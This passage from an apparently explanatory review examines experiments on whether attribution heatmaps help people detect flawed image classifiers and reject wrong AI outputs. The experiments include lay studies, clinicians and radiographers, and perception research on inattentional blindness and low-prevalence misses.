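| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 67% ± 10 | 58% ± 12 |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 76% ± 9 | 68% ± 11 |

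None of the differences from the group without maps was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even people who could see the oracle map while they answered chose the better model only 76% of the time.

However, the study had only 42 usable participants in seven groups, and the written answers in its appendix show that each group had five to seven people. The 95% intervals in the table match a calculation that treats every answer as independent. Under that assumption, a comparison had an 80% chance of reaching significance only if maps raised accuracy from 68% to about 89% on the first task, or from 57% to about 83% on the second. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the effect would have to be even larger to have that chance of being detected. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a benefit of about 21 points, which is what Grad-CAM gave in the husky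 scenario.

Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the models, and report that explanations improved these descriptions. Their evidence is that 5 of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned how one of the models reacted to cars, compared with 1 of the 6 without maps. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM did not help, since only 3 of the 24 people shown those maps mentioned it.

On the blurring task, people's descriptions were worse when they had maps. When the model had found no train or bus in the original image, blurring did not change its output. Five of the six people without maps noticed this simple pattern, compared with 3 of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and 4 of the 12 with oracle maps. Even with such small groups, the difference between people without maps and those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM is unlikely to be due to chance. People who had maps throughout mostly described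 how they read each map, while people who had them only with the examples more often looked for similar images. Reading one map at a time may have distracted people from patterns across images.

### Eye-catching captions

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, reports an experiment in which attribution maps were close to useless. The researchers trained networks on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a word printed on each. The word always matched the picture for one network and was always random for another. To find out whether each network relied on the picture or the word, they tested it on photographs without words. For taxis, every network relied mainly on the picture.

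Fifty Mechanical Turk workers each looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps for one of these two networks. They saw four images at a time and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. With the maps, they correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Whenever one type of map led people to the right answer, the other did not. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

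For taxis, workers thought that the network trained with matching words relied mainly on the caption. A mistake like this would lead an overseer to reject a sound model. Workers probably made it because the maps picked up the sharp edges of the printed words, as they did with the watermarks that Clark and colleagues used. But workers might have suspected the caption even without maps, because a word printed on a photograph looks odd, and the experiment had no group without maps to test this.

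### How accurate does a map have to be?

The methods that Colin and colleagues compared differed in appearance as well as accuracy, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of accuracy. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only accuracy. They generated wiggly curves and hid a small peak or valley in each. A simulated AI labelled a curve "A" if it contained the peak and "B" if it contained the valley. Similar bumps occurred at random all along the curve, so a person could hardly tell which one mattered without help.

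For a quarter of the 200 participants, a heatmap covered exactly the right stretch of each curve. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. Participants predicted the AI's label for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without feedback. The heatmap was visible throughout but did not reveal the label.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Accuracy on the last 20 curves | Participants who named the rule |
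|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy at 70% overlap was significantly lower than at 100% and barely above guessing, so a map could be mostly right and still be nearly useless for this task. Making the map even worse had little further effect, and the result for 85% was inconclusive. In Zhou and colleagues' bird-photograph experiment, the best method put 69% of its attribution in the region that mattered. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that current maps may not be accurate enough to rely on.

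Perfect maps did not help everyone either. With 100% overlap, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the last 20 curves right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. People also judged their own understanding poorly. At 55% overlap, where the average participant was practically guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

Baer and colleagues did not include a group without maps, so they cannot tell whether the shifted maps misled people or just gave them no useful information. Their AI also made no mistakes and used a legitimate rule, so the experiment tested whether people can learn what a model does. Someone looking for a shortcut would also have to recognise it as one.

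### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in their tasks. In the husky scenario, a single broad feature decided the output, so a participant who saw the background highlighted could name the snow and apply the rule to the next picture. In the experiment with curves, the map showed which stretch mattered, but participants still had to work out what about it mattered, and most failed. Participants in the study by Im and colleagues had to form an idea of two models at once and then judge which was more likely to be right.

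The number of examples explains less. In the husky scenario, Grad-CAM users were well ahead after five images, while many of Im and colleagues' participants had not learned the oracle's rules after 32 examples. The kind of example probably matters more. The classifier misclassified half of the husky and wolf images shown, so even people without maps could see that something other than the animal was driving the output. An overseer who tests a model on images from its original source may see hardly any errors.

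The network trained with captions that always matched the pictures comes closest to that situation, and its maps misled people about the taxis. But those workers saw only four images at a time, and the study did not test Grad-CAM, so the result does not rule out that a trained overseer with better maps could do well.

A conspicuous feature can help or hinder people trying to interpret a map. Snow was large and easy to name, which made the map easy to interpret. Captions were just as easy to notice and name, but the maps highlighted them even when the network relied on the picture. The colour bias in Two4Two was important to the model's predictions, but it was only a tendency across many pictures, so no single map could have shown it.

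Most of these experiments also gave participants hints that an overseer would not have. Colin and colleagues told participants that the AI made mistakes and had them practise using explanations to infer its rules. Sixt and colleagues named the five attributes to consider, and the caption experiment offered only two possibilities. An overseer looking for an unknown shortcut has to answer an open question, and open questions were much harder. Even with a perfect map, only 14 of Baer and colleagues' 51 participants could say what the AI was using.

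## Whether people catch individual wrong outputs

Checking a single output is a narrower task than judging a whole model, and researchers find it easier to study because they can use a model's ordinary mistakes instead of planting a flaw. They have also tested more doctors on this task than on any other.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, showed people a picture, a neural network's label for it and the network's confidence in that label, then asked whether the label was correct. About half of the 320 lay participants judged ImageNet pictures, which cover 1,000 mostly familiar categories, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds.

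Each person worked with one kind of help throughout. One group saw only the label and the confidence score. Two groups also saw an attribution map, made with either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small share of pixels that gives the label the highest score. A fourth group saw a placebo map from a separate network that highlights the most prominent object in any picture. This map does not depend on the classifier. The last group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that were most similar to the new picture, measured by the classifier's internal features.

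The researchers chose 450 pictures for each task. The network labeled 150 correctly and 150 incorrectly. The other 150 were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly so that the network would mislabel them. Because two thirds of the labels were wrong, a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
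|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Placebo map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown Grad-CAM maps did almost exactly as well as people without a map, and only half a point better than people shown a placebo. With about 32 people in each group, these results are consistent with a true effect of up to about four points in either direction. People shown the nearest training pictures did best. They did significantly better than the Grad-CAM and placebo groups, but the paper does not report a significant advantage over the group without a map.

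Every group did worse on dogs than someone who rejected everything would have. People shown Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than people without a map, but the small drop with Grad-CAM could easily be chance. Nguyen and colleagues' claim that maps hurt performance on this task is therefore established only for Extremal Perturbation.

The researchers attribute the weak results to the fact that a map often highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong. In one of their examples, the network labels a bee eater as a lorikeet, and the Grad-CAM map covers the bird, as it would if the label were correct. Three photographs of lorikeets are more useful because they show a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacks. This comparison fails for dogs when the wrong breed looks nearly identical to the right one. In those cases, the nearest pictures made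 the wrong label look plausible.

The 11 machine-learning researchers did not do noticeably better than lay people. Five of them used Grad-CAM and averaged 68.0%, while six used nearest pictures and averaged 76.7%. The paper calls the second method "far more effective" for experts, but the groups are too small to support that claim. Even if every answer were independent, a gap of this size would arise by chance about 8% of the time. No experts worked without an explanation, so the comparison can't show whether Grad-CAM helped or harmed them.

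### The same maps on ordinary images

The results look better for heatmaps when the mix of right and wrong labels is more natural. The researchers reweighted the answers on unaltered pictures to match how often each kind of case occurs in ImageNet, where the network is right about 73% of the time. They compared people with an automatic rule that accepts the label if the network's confidence is at least 0.55 and otherwise rejects it. The rule was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the label and the confidence score, and up to 88.8% for people with heatmaps.

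Nguyen and colleagues attribute about half of the total gain over the rule to the heatmaps. But they count the placebo map as a heatmap, and people using any of the three kinds beat the rule by roughly six to eight points. So people also scored about two or more points higher with the placebo, which contained no information about the classifier, than with no map. The placebo may have helped them find the object in a cluttered picture or led them to look more carefully.

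The two analyses probably differ partly because explanations changed how readily people accepted the network's labels. People shown Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation or nearest-neighbor images accepted labels more readily than people without an explanation, which raises accuracy when most labels are right but lowers it when two thirds are wrong. This can't explain the whole difference, because people shown the placebo rejected more labels than the other groups and still did well on ordinary images.

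For dogs, the confidence rule was right 81.1% of the time on ordinary images. People did worse than the rule with or without heatmaps, and only the group shown nearest pictures did better, at 82.9%. A hospital or company with non-expert checkers could have caught errors more reliably by using the confidence score instead of people. The rule did have a slight advantage, because the researchers had tuned its cut-off on the same pool of images from which they drew the test pictures. Chapagai and colleagues likewise found that when software did the checking, confidence was a better warning of error than maps.

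### Automatic scores and human performance

Developers usually evaluate maps without testing them on people. In the "pointing game", a map passes if its brightest point falls inside a box a person drew around the object. Two related scores measure how much the highlighted area overlaps the box. Nguyen and colleagues calculated all three scores for their Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation maps and compared them with how often people judged the same pictures correctly.

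For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations between the score and human accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22. In every other combination they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even at 0.22, the score accounted for only about 5% of the variation in human accuracy between pictures.

The true correlation may be somewhat stronger than the measured one, because only about two people judged each picture with each kind of help. Human accuracy on a picture was therefore usually 0%, 50% or 100%, and that much noise pulls any correlation towards zero. The comparison also used only pictures that the network had labelled correctly, so it tested only whether well-placed maps help people accept correct labels. There is little reason to expect such maps to help people reject wrong labels, since a map that falls squarely on a bee eater gets a full score for placement even if the network has labelled the bird a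 lorikeet.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Doctors know far more about their images than most people know about dog breeds, so they might make better use of a map. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read nine vignettes, short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

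The clinicians judged two patients without AI as a baseline. For six others they saw a model's predictions, which came from a standard model for three patients and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The heatmaps for the biased predictions exposed the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

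| Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). If the clinicians had recognised and ignored every biased prediction, accuracy should have returned to about the baseline, a recovery of 11.3 points. The heatmaps achieved an estimated fifth of that, but the interval runs from a slight loss of accuracy to nearly two thirds of the full recovery. The data therefore clearly exclude a full recovery, but they don't establish the researchers' conclusion that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm.

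A benefit at the top of that range would mean about seven more correct judgements in every hundred when the model is biased, which would matter in a hospital. So the experiment is good evidence that heatmaps are not a sufficient safeguard, but not that they are useless.

It also measured diagnosis, which may not improve even when people detect a bias. A physician might see that the map highlights bone, conclude that the model is unreliable, and still misdiagnose the patient because the case is hard. Another might ignore the map and get the diagnosis right from the laboratory results. To count the clinicians who noticed the bias, the researchers would have had to ask them whether the model was sound and what it was basing its predictions on.

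### Favourable ratings and few tests of safety

Most clinical studies of explanations are much smaller. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. Of these, 37 included attribution methods. The median study had 10 evaluators, and 21 studies only collected opinions or had a few specialists look over the explanations, without measuring whether diagnoses changed.

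The table shows what the studies found, counting only those that measured an outcome explicitly. It includes every type of explanation.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Diagnoses and decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 5 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

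Only six studies explicitly tested "safety", which here means whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting incorrect outputs. The two with positive results did not use attribution maps. One gave 10 clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases.

The negative results also need careful interpretation. In one study, 10 clinicians went along with the AI in 86% of cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. That is alarming, but we can learn little from it about explanations without knowing how often the same clinicians would have gone along without one. The other negative study, with 28 clinicians, is more informative because it added detail in stages. Breast cancer diagnoses became less accurate as the clinicians moved from a bare AI output to maps of the tumour's location.

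Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, which they left out of their count because people had designed the explanations by hand. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. Because the explanations were handmade, this result makes it harder to blame the failures entirely on inaccurate attribution methods.

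An explanation that made clinicians more confident in every output, right or wrong, would also raise trust ratings, so the favourable ratings are not evidence of better oversight.

The 23 positive results for diagnoses are ambiguous for another reason. Some studies compared AI with explanations to no AI, so the prediction alone may have produced the whole improvement. Ud Din and colleagues list as one example of a positive effect a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in an experiment with neurosurgeons, which also measured the effect of the prediction separately.

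### Neurosurgeons who saw the prediction before the map

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to classify the tumour in each of 25 brain MRI scans as either a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, the doctors gave their own answer, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their answer, then saw a SmoothGrad map and could revise it again. The researchers chose SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it reflected the model's decisions most faithfully in their tests.

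The doctors' average accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, then to 88.5% when they also saw the attribution map. The first increase was significant, but the second was not (p = 0.35). With both aids, the doctors were about as accurate as the AI alone (88.0%).

The averages don't show what happened when the AI was wrong. But the paper also gives the number of readings in which the doctor and the AI were each right or wrong, so the readings where the AI was wrong can be separated from those where it was right.

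| Doctors' correct readings | AI right (670 readings) | AI wrong (89 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 576 (86%) | 50 (56%) |
| After seeing the prediction | 612 (91%) | 42 (47%) |
| After also seeing the map | 616 (92%) | 43 (48%) |

The AI's wrong predictions led doctors to abandon eight correct answers. After they saw the attribution maps, three doctors' answers moved away from the AI's mistake and two moved towards it, for a net recovery of one.

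In signal detection terms, a doctor flags the AI's prediction by giving a different grade. The pooled figures give a d′, which measures how well doctors told wrong predictions from right ones, of 1.23 for their initial answers, 1.29 after they saw the prediction and 1.36 after they saw the map. The criterion c, which measures their reluctance to disagree with the prediction, rose from 0.46 to 0.72 after they saw the prediction and stayed there after they saw the map. Seeing the prediction mainly made doctors more reluctant to disagree with it, and seeing the map hardly changed either measure.

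These figures can't rule out a useful effect, because the 89 readings come from only three scans. Jin and colleagues also question the recorded grade of one of those scans, so the AI may have made only two real errors. The map always came last, so doctors had already answered twice before seeing it, and they then changed only 13 of 759 answers. A map shown with the prediction might have had more influence, for better or worse.

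The doctors' comments suggest that the maps helped so little because they showed which region mattered but gave no reason or clinical description that a doctor could check. A strange-looking map was also not a reliable sign of error. Doctors rated how well each map agreed with their own judgement from 0 to 10, and one map for a correct prediction averaged 3.1, while the map for one of the wrong predictions averaged 4.1. A doctor who distrusted the AI whenever the map looked odd would also have rejected some correct predictions.

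Before seeing each map, the 35 neurosurgeons were asked whether they wanted an explanation, and 23 of them said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. They were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the AI. This is a sensible way to save time, but it leaves out the cases in which the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, which happened in 39 of the 89 initial readings.

### Radiographers who saw the map before the prediction

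In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones looked for abnormalities such as fractures in X-rays of the arm and hand. They judged each image, saw a heatmap and then judged the image again. They learned the AI's diagnosis and its confidence only after going through all the images in an examination.

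The AI had done well on images from the collection the researchers used to train it, but it was right about only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the experiment. Its error rate was 43%, compared with 12% for the AI in the neurosurgeons' experiment.

| Participants' accuracy | No AI | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
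| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

The heatmap did not noticeably improve accuracy in any of these groups. In cases with an abnormality, accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount after participants saw the heatmap. Perhaps some had spotted a fracture but dismissed it when the map highlighted something else. The study did not examine this, so this explanation is a guess.

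The last column can't be compared fairly with the first two, so it is weak evidence that a plain diagnosis helps and a heatmap does not. The first two columns count one answer per image, while the last counts one per examination, given after participants had seen every image in the examination twice. A fracture that is invisible from the front may be obvious from the side, so participants would probably have done better by then even without AI. The before-and-after comparison for the heatmap is sounder because it uses the same image each time.

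Rainey and colleagues also recorded how often people changed their minds after seeing a heatmap. Students said they had done so in 23.5% of cases, and qualified radiographers in 14.3%. The students' accuracy fell from 49.9% to 45.6%, while the radiographers' barely changed. The researchers don't report a test of that difference, but it shows that people who change their minds more often don't necessarily catch more errors.

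Trust in the AI fell in both groups during the study, by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5. This was reasonable, since the AI was wrong almost half the time. But trusting the AI less in general did not help participants recognize which of its outputs to reject. On the examinations that the AI got wrong, they were less accurate after seeing its diagnosis than before.

All these participants worked under poor conditions. Each saw only three examinations, and more than 40% took part on a mobile phone. Their low accuracy without AI makes it hard to predict how experienced readers at proper workstations would respond to the same maps.

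### A live emergency department

Clinicians might behave differently with real patients than in experiments. In a review, Ud Din and colleagues cite a deployment during the COVID-19 pandemic in which emergency physicians saw Grad-CAM heatmaps on chest X-rays but reportedly did not change their diagnoses. They call it a "critical real-world counterpoint" to the experiments.

In *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) introduced the tool at two emergency departments in Southern California and surveyed physicians about 202 X-rays. In 41 responses (20%), physicians said the overlay had contributed to a medical decision. They cited the final diagnosis in six of these responses, and further tests or the treatment plan in others. Some physicians reported that the overlay had drawn their attention to subtle signs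 of pneumonia they had missed.

The overlay was not an attribution map either. Its colours showed the model's estimate of the probability of pneumonia at every point in the image, so it displayed the prediction itself rather than an explanation of it. Carlile and colleagues did not measure whether the physicians' decisions were correct, or how often the physicians noticed that the overlay was wrong. Busy doctors in the deployment found the heatmap easy to use and sometimes acted on it, but this is not evidence about whether attribution maps help anyone catch errors.

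### Correct advice and a map that points to it

Some experiments do find that visual explanations help. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist, with or without an annotation on the X-ray. They were most accurate when the advice was annotated and labelled as coming from an AI. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the gain from the standard model was also 1.5 points larger with heatmaps than without, although a difference that small could be chance.

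Annotations could plausibly make physicians who aren't radiologists more accurate, because these physicians may not know where to look and an annotation can show them the abnormality. But all the advice in the X-ray experiment was correct, so annotations would have raised accuracy just as much if they had only persuaded physicians to accept whatever the AI told them. To count as an aid to oversight, annotations would also have to help physicians reject wrong advice.

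Pointing may work less well in that case. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) showed 36 radiologists the regions that had influenced an AI's decisions on 20 lung scans. The radiologists described each highlighted area in their own words. They agreed on what the area basically was, such as a nodule or a blood vessel, in only 5 of 41 cases. This standard of agreement is strict, since on average well over half of them gave the same answer, but the result confirms that even specialists can interpret the same highlight differently.

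Three of the scans showed benign cases that the AI had classified as cancer. Most radiologists described the highlighted areas in these scans as nodules, and they used some of the terms that suggest cancer significantly more often than for the benign cases that the AI got right. Apparently, the AI was misled by areas that also looked suspicious to the radiologists. A map that highlights such an area gives a radiologist no reason to overrule the AI, and may even make its mistake more convincing. But Gandomkar and colleagues had no group without maps, so the radiologists might have found the same areas just as suspicious without them.

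## Why people miss what is in front of them

Most experiments with attribution maps record what people decide, not what they look at or notice. So when a map fails to help, it is unclear whether people overlooked the evidence (premise 2) or noticed it but did not take it as a sign of a flaw (premise 3). Research on perception and judgement can help separate the two. Much of that research used other displays, such as plain X-rays or letters on a screen, so it often provides predictions about attribution maps rather than findings.

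### Search, recognition and decision errors

In some of the earliest eye-tracking research in medicine, Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked while they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how they sorted the nodules that radiologists missed. They counted a radiologist as having looked at a nodule if the gaze came within 2.8° of it, about 3 cm on a screen 60 cm away.

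| Error | What the eyes did | Share of errors | Equivalent for an overseer with a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Never reached the nodule | About 30% | Never looks at the highlight on a hospital tag |
| Recognition | Rested on it for less than 600 milliseconds | About 25% | Looks at the highlight without registering it |
| Decision | Rested on it for longer | About 45% | Registers the highlight but considers it harmless |

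An aid that only made radiologists look at every nodule could have prevented at most 30% of these errors. It would probably have prevented fewer, because some radiologists would have looked at a nodule and still missed or dismissed it.

The proportion of each kind of error depends on the task. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that researchers traditionally expect each kind to make up roughly a third of errors in bone, breast and lung images. In the studies that *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reviews, decision errors were less common on chest CT scans than on X-rays. Search errors were almost absent when readers viewed a virtual fly-through of the colon, but made up about half the errors for tiny calcium deposits in three-dimensional mammograms.

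The boundary between recognition and decision errors is also rough. Some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a gaze of 700 milliseconds doesn't prove that a radiologist recognised the nodule and rejected it.

Search errors should be the smallest problem for attribution maps, since a bright patch attracts the eye. Decision errors are a more obvious concern. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people approved of a model they knew was biased.

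### Inattentional blindness

People often fail to notice an obvious object when their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe tested whether this happens to experts in their own field. Radiologists scrolled through five sets of lung CT images looking for nodules, and the researchers had put a picture of a gorilla into a few of the slices. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that only 4 of the 24 radiologists and none of the novices noticed it.

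*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review that found five radiology papers on the subject, notes that some of the unexpected objects in these experiments were clinically relevant, such as a large breast mass. Missing a mass could matter more than missing a gorilla, which has no medical meaning.

If the effect carries over to attribution maps, a radiologist checking whether a model has found pneumonia could miss a highlight on the metal token in the corner of an X-ray. The comparison isn't exact, because the gorilla was part of the scan and a heatmap is a coloured layer added to attract attention. An overseer also knows to check the map, while the radiologists had no reason to check for gorillas.

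Adebayo and colleagues came closest to testing whether people using attribution maps miss model flaws through inattention. They compared participants who had been told about possible shortcuts with participants who had not. If inattention were the main obstacle, the warning should have made the maps more useful, but with SmoothGrad maps the median ratings were the same in both groups. The comparison is crude, but it gives no sign that people missed the shortcut just because they weren't looking for one.

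Training can probably reduce this kind of blindness for anything a trainer can name in advance. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists learn which unexpected abnormalities to look for, and may have specific search strategies for them, so they don't usually find them by chance. An overseer could similarly learn to check a map for highlights on tokens, printed text and image borders. Such training would help less with shortcuts nobody has thought of.

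### When flaws are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect in a working hospital (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*). Over nine months, they added mammograms of 50 women with cancer and 50 without, under fictitious names, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers.

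| | Hospital, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the hospital. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two. The criterion was 0.44 higher in the hospital than in the laboratory, which means the radiologists wanted more evidence before they flagged a case. The difference in d′ could easily be due to chance, because radiologists read each cancer only once in the hospital.

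The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, radiologists knew that they were in a study and that their answers would not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful, but could not test the claim. A hospital can't raise the share of cancers to 50% without its radiologists noticing, and a laboratory would need thousands of healthy cases to lower it to 1%.

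Laboratory studies also usually find a change in criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their d′ did not change significantly. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

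With this shift, overseers could catch substantially fewer flawed models. In the earlier worked example, overseers with maps had a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 38%. If rarity raised their criterion by 0.44, as it did in the hospital, they would catch only about 53% of the flawed models and flag about 23% of the sound ones. User studies of attribution maps have not tested whether rarity has this effect. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, two thirds of the labels were wrong, so participants had good reason to expect errors.

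Any one kind of flaw is rarer than flaws overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. An overseer who often sees models that rely on hospital tags may therefore miss one that relies on the scanner's colour scheme.

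Oversight might suffer less than these experiments suggest, because overseers seldom learn quickly whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift toward reporting no target was much larger when people got feedback after every trial. Most of that feedback confirms that no target was there, so people may learn to expect none. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more borderline items as targets.

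### Attempts to make people find rare targets

Many remedies have failed, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a forced delay before the answer, a video camera pointed at the participant and a display shown in two halves. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help either, which is surprising because people remember very little about where they have looked (*Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*).

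Another team eliminated the effect by asking people which item most resembled the target instead of whether a target was present. But with this question, people pick an item from every image, even when there is no target. The effect returned when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item was a target.

Becker and colleagues had more success by mixing known targets into the ordinary work. Their 102 participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and a tenth of the ordinary images contained one. Half the participants also got 50 extra images scattered randomly among the ordinary ones, all with a T, and the computer circled the T after they answered. The others got their extra images in one block. Both methods significantly raised the hit rate on the ordinary images, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%, so people had not just become readier to answer "yes". Airports similarly project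 fictitious weapons into luggage X-rays to monitor and train screeners.

The benefit was narrow, however. When participants searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra images had contained it. Eye tracking indicated that the extra images drew people's gaze towards similar shapes without making them inspect more of the display. Mixing models with planted flaws into overseers' workload would probably help them find flaws of the same kind, but overseers who had practised on hospital tags might be no better at noticing a blurred background.

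### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists who have found one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss another, an effect traditionally called satisfaction of search. Eye tracking shows that they usually keep looking after the first find, although the name suggests that they stop. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* reports that in radiology studies by Berbaum and others, most of these misses involved abnormalities that the radiologist had looked at. In an experiment by Samuel and colleagues, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed, and recognition errors were 20% more common when an image contained more than one target. When the first abnormality was as serious as a major fracture, all the later misses could be recognition or decision errors.

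An attribution map often has several bright patches. Suppose a pneumonia detector uses both a cloudy area of the lung and the token in the corner, and the map highlights both. An overseer who sees the lung patch first has found a good reason for the output and may then pay less attention to the token. This prediction comes from images with two abnormalities, and apparently no one has tested it with attribution maps. It also stretches the original finding, because the lung patch is reassuring, whereas a fracture is a problem.

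The effect would do less harm when an overseer finds a flaw first, since one serious flaw is enough to reject a model. It would still matter if the developers fixed that flaw and everyone then assumed the model was sound.

### Regions that an aid leaves unmarked

People may also look where an aid points and neglect the rest of the image. The evidence for this is mixed, and it comes from studies of boxes and similar prompts, not attribution maps. In a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, readers with AI support looked longer at the lesions and looked at less of the breast, but their diagnoses were more accurate.

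Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the opposite on chest X-rays. Three radiologists read 180 images with boxes around suspected nodules and, at least two weeks later, without boxes. On images where the box was correct, they first looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner with boxes. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. But all three read the images with boxes first, so they may have read faster the second time.

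The analysis of eye movements left out images with a nodule that the boxes missed, where neglect would do the most harm. The paper does give the radiologists' accuracy on 12 such images that had no box. Two radiologists did slightly better in the session with boxes than in the one without, getting 8 right instead of 7 and 7 instead of 5, but the third got 2 right instead of 8. The third was also the fastest reader and the most likely to go along with the boxes. Three people are too few to show how common this behaviour is, but an average over many readers could easily hide it.

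The closest result for attribution maps comes from an experiment by Rainey and colleagues, in which radiographers became less accurate on images with an abnormality after they saw a heatmap. They may have neglected areas outside the highlights, but several other things could also explain the drop. Such neglect is mainly a danger for someone who checks single outputs. Concentrating on the highlights is less risky for an overseer who wants to know whether a model uses a shortcut, provided that the map is accurate.

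### Automation bias

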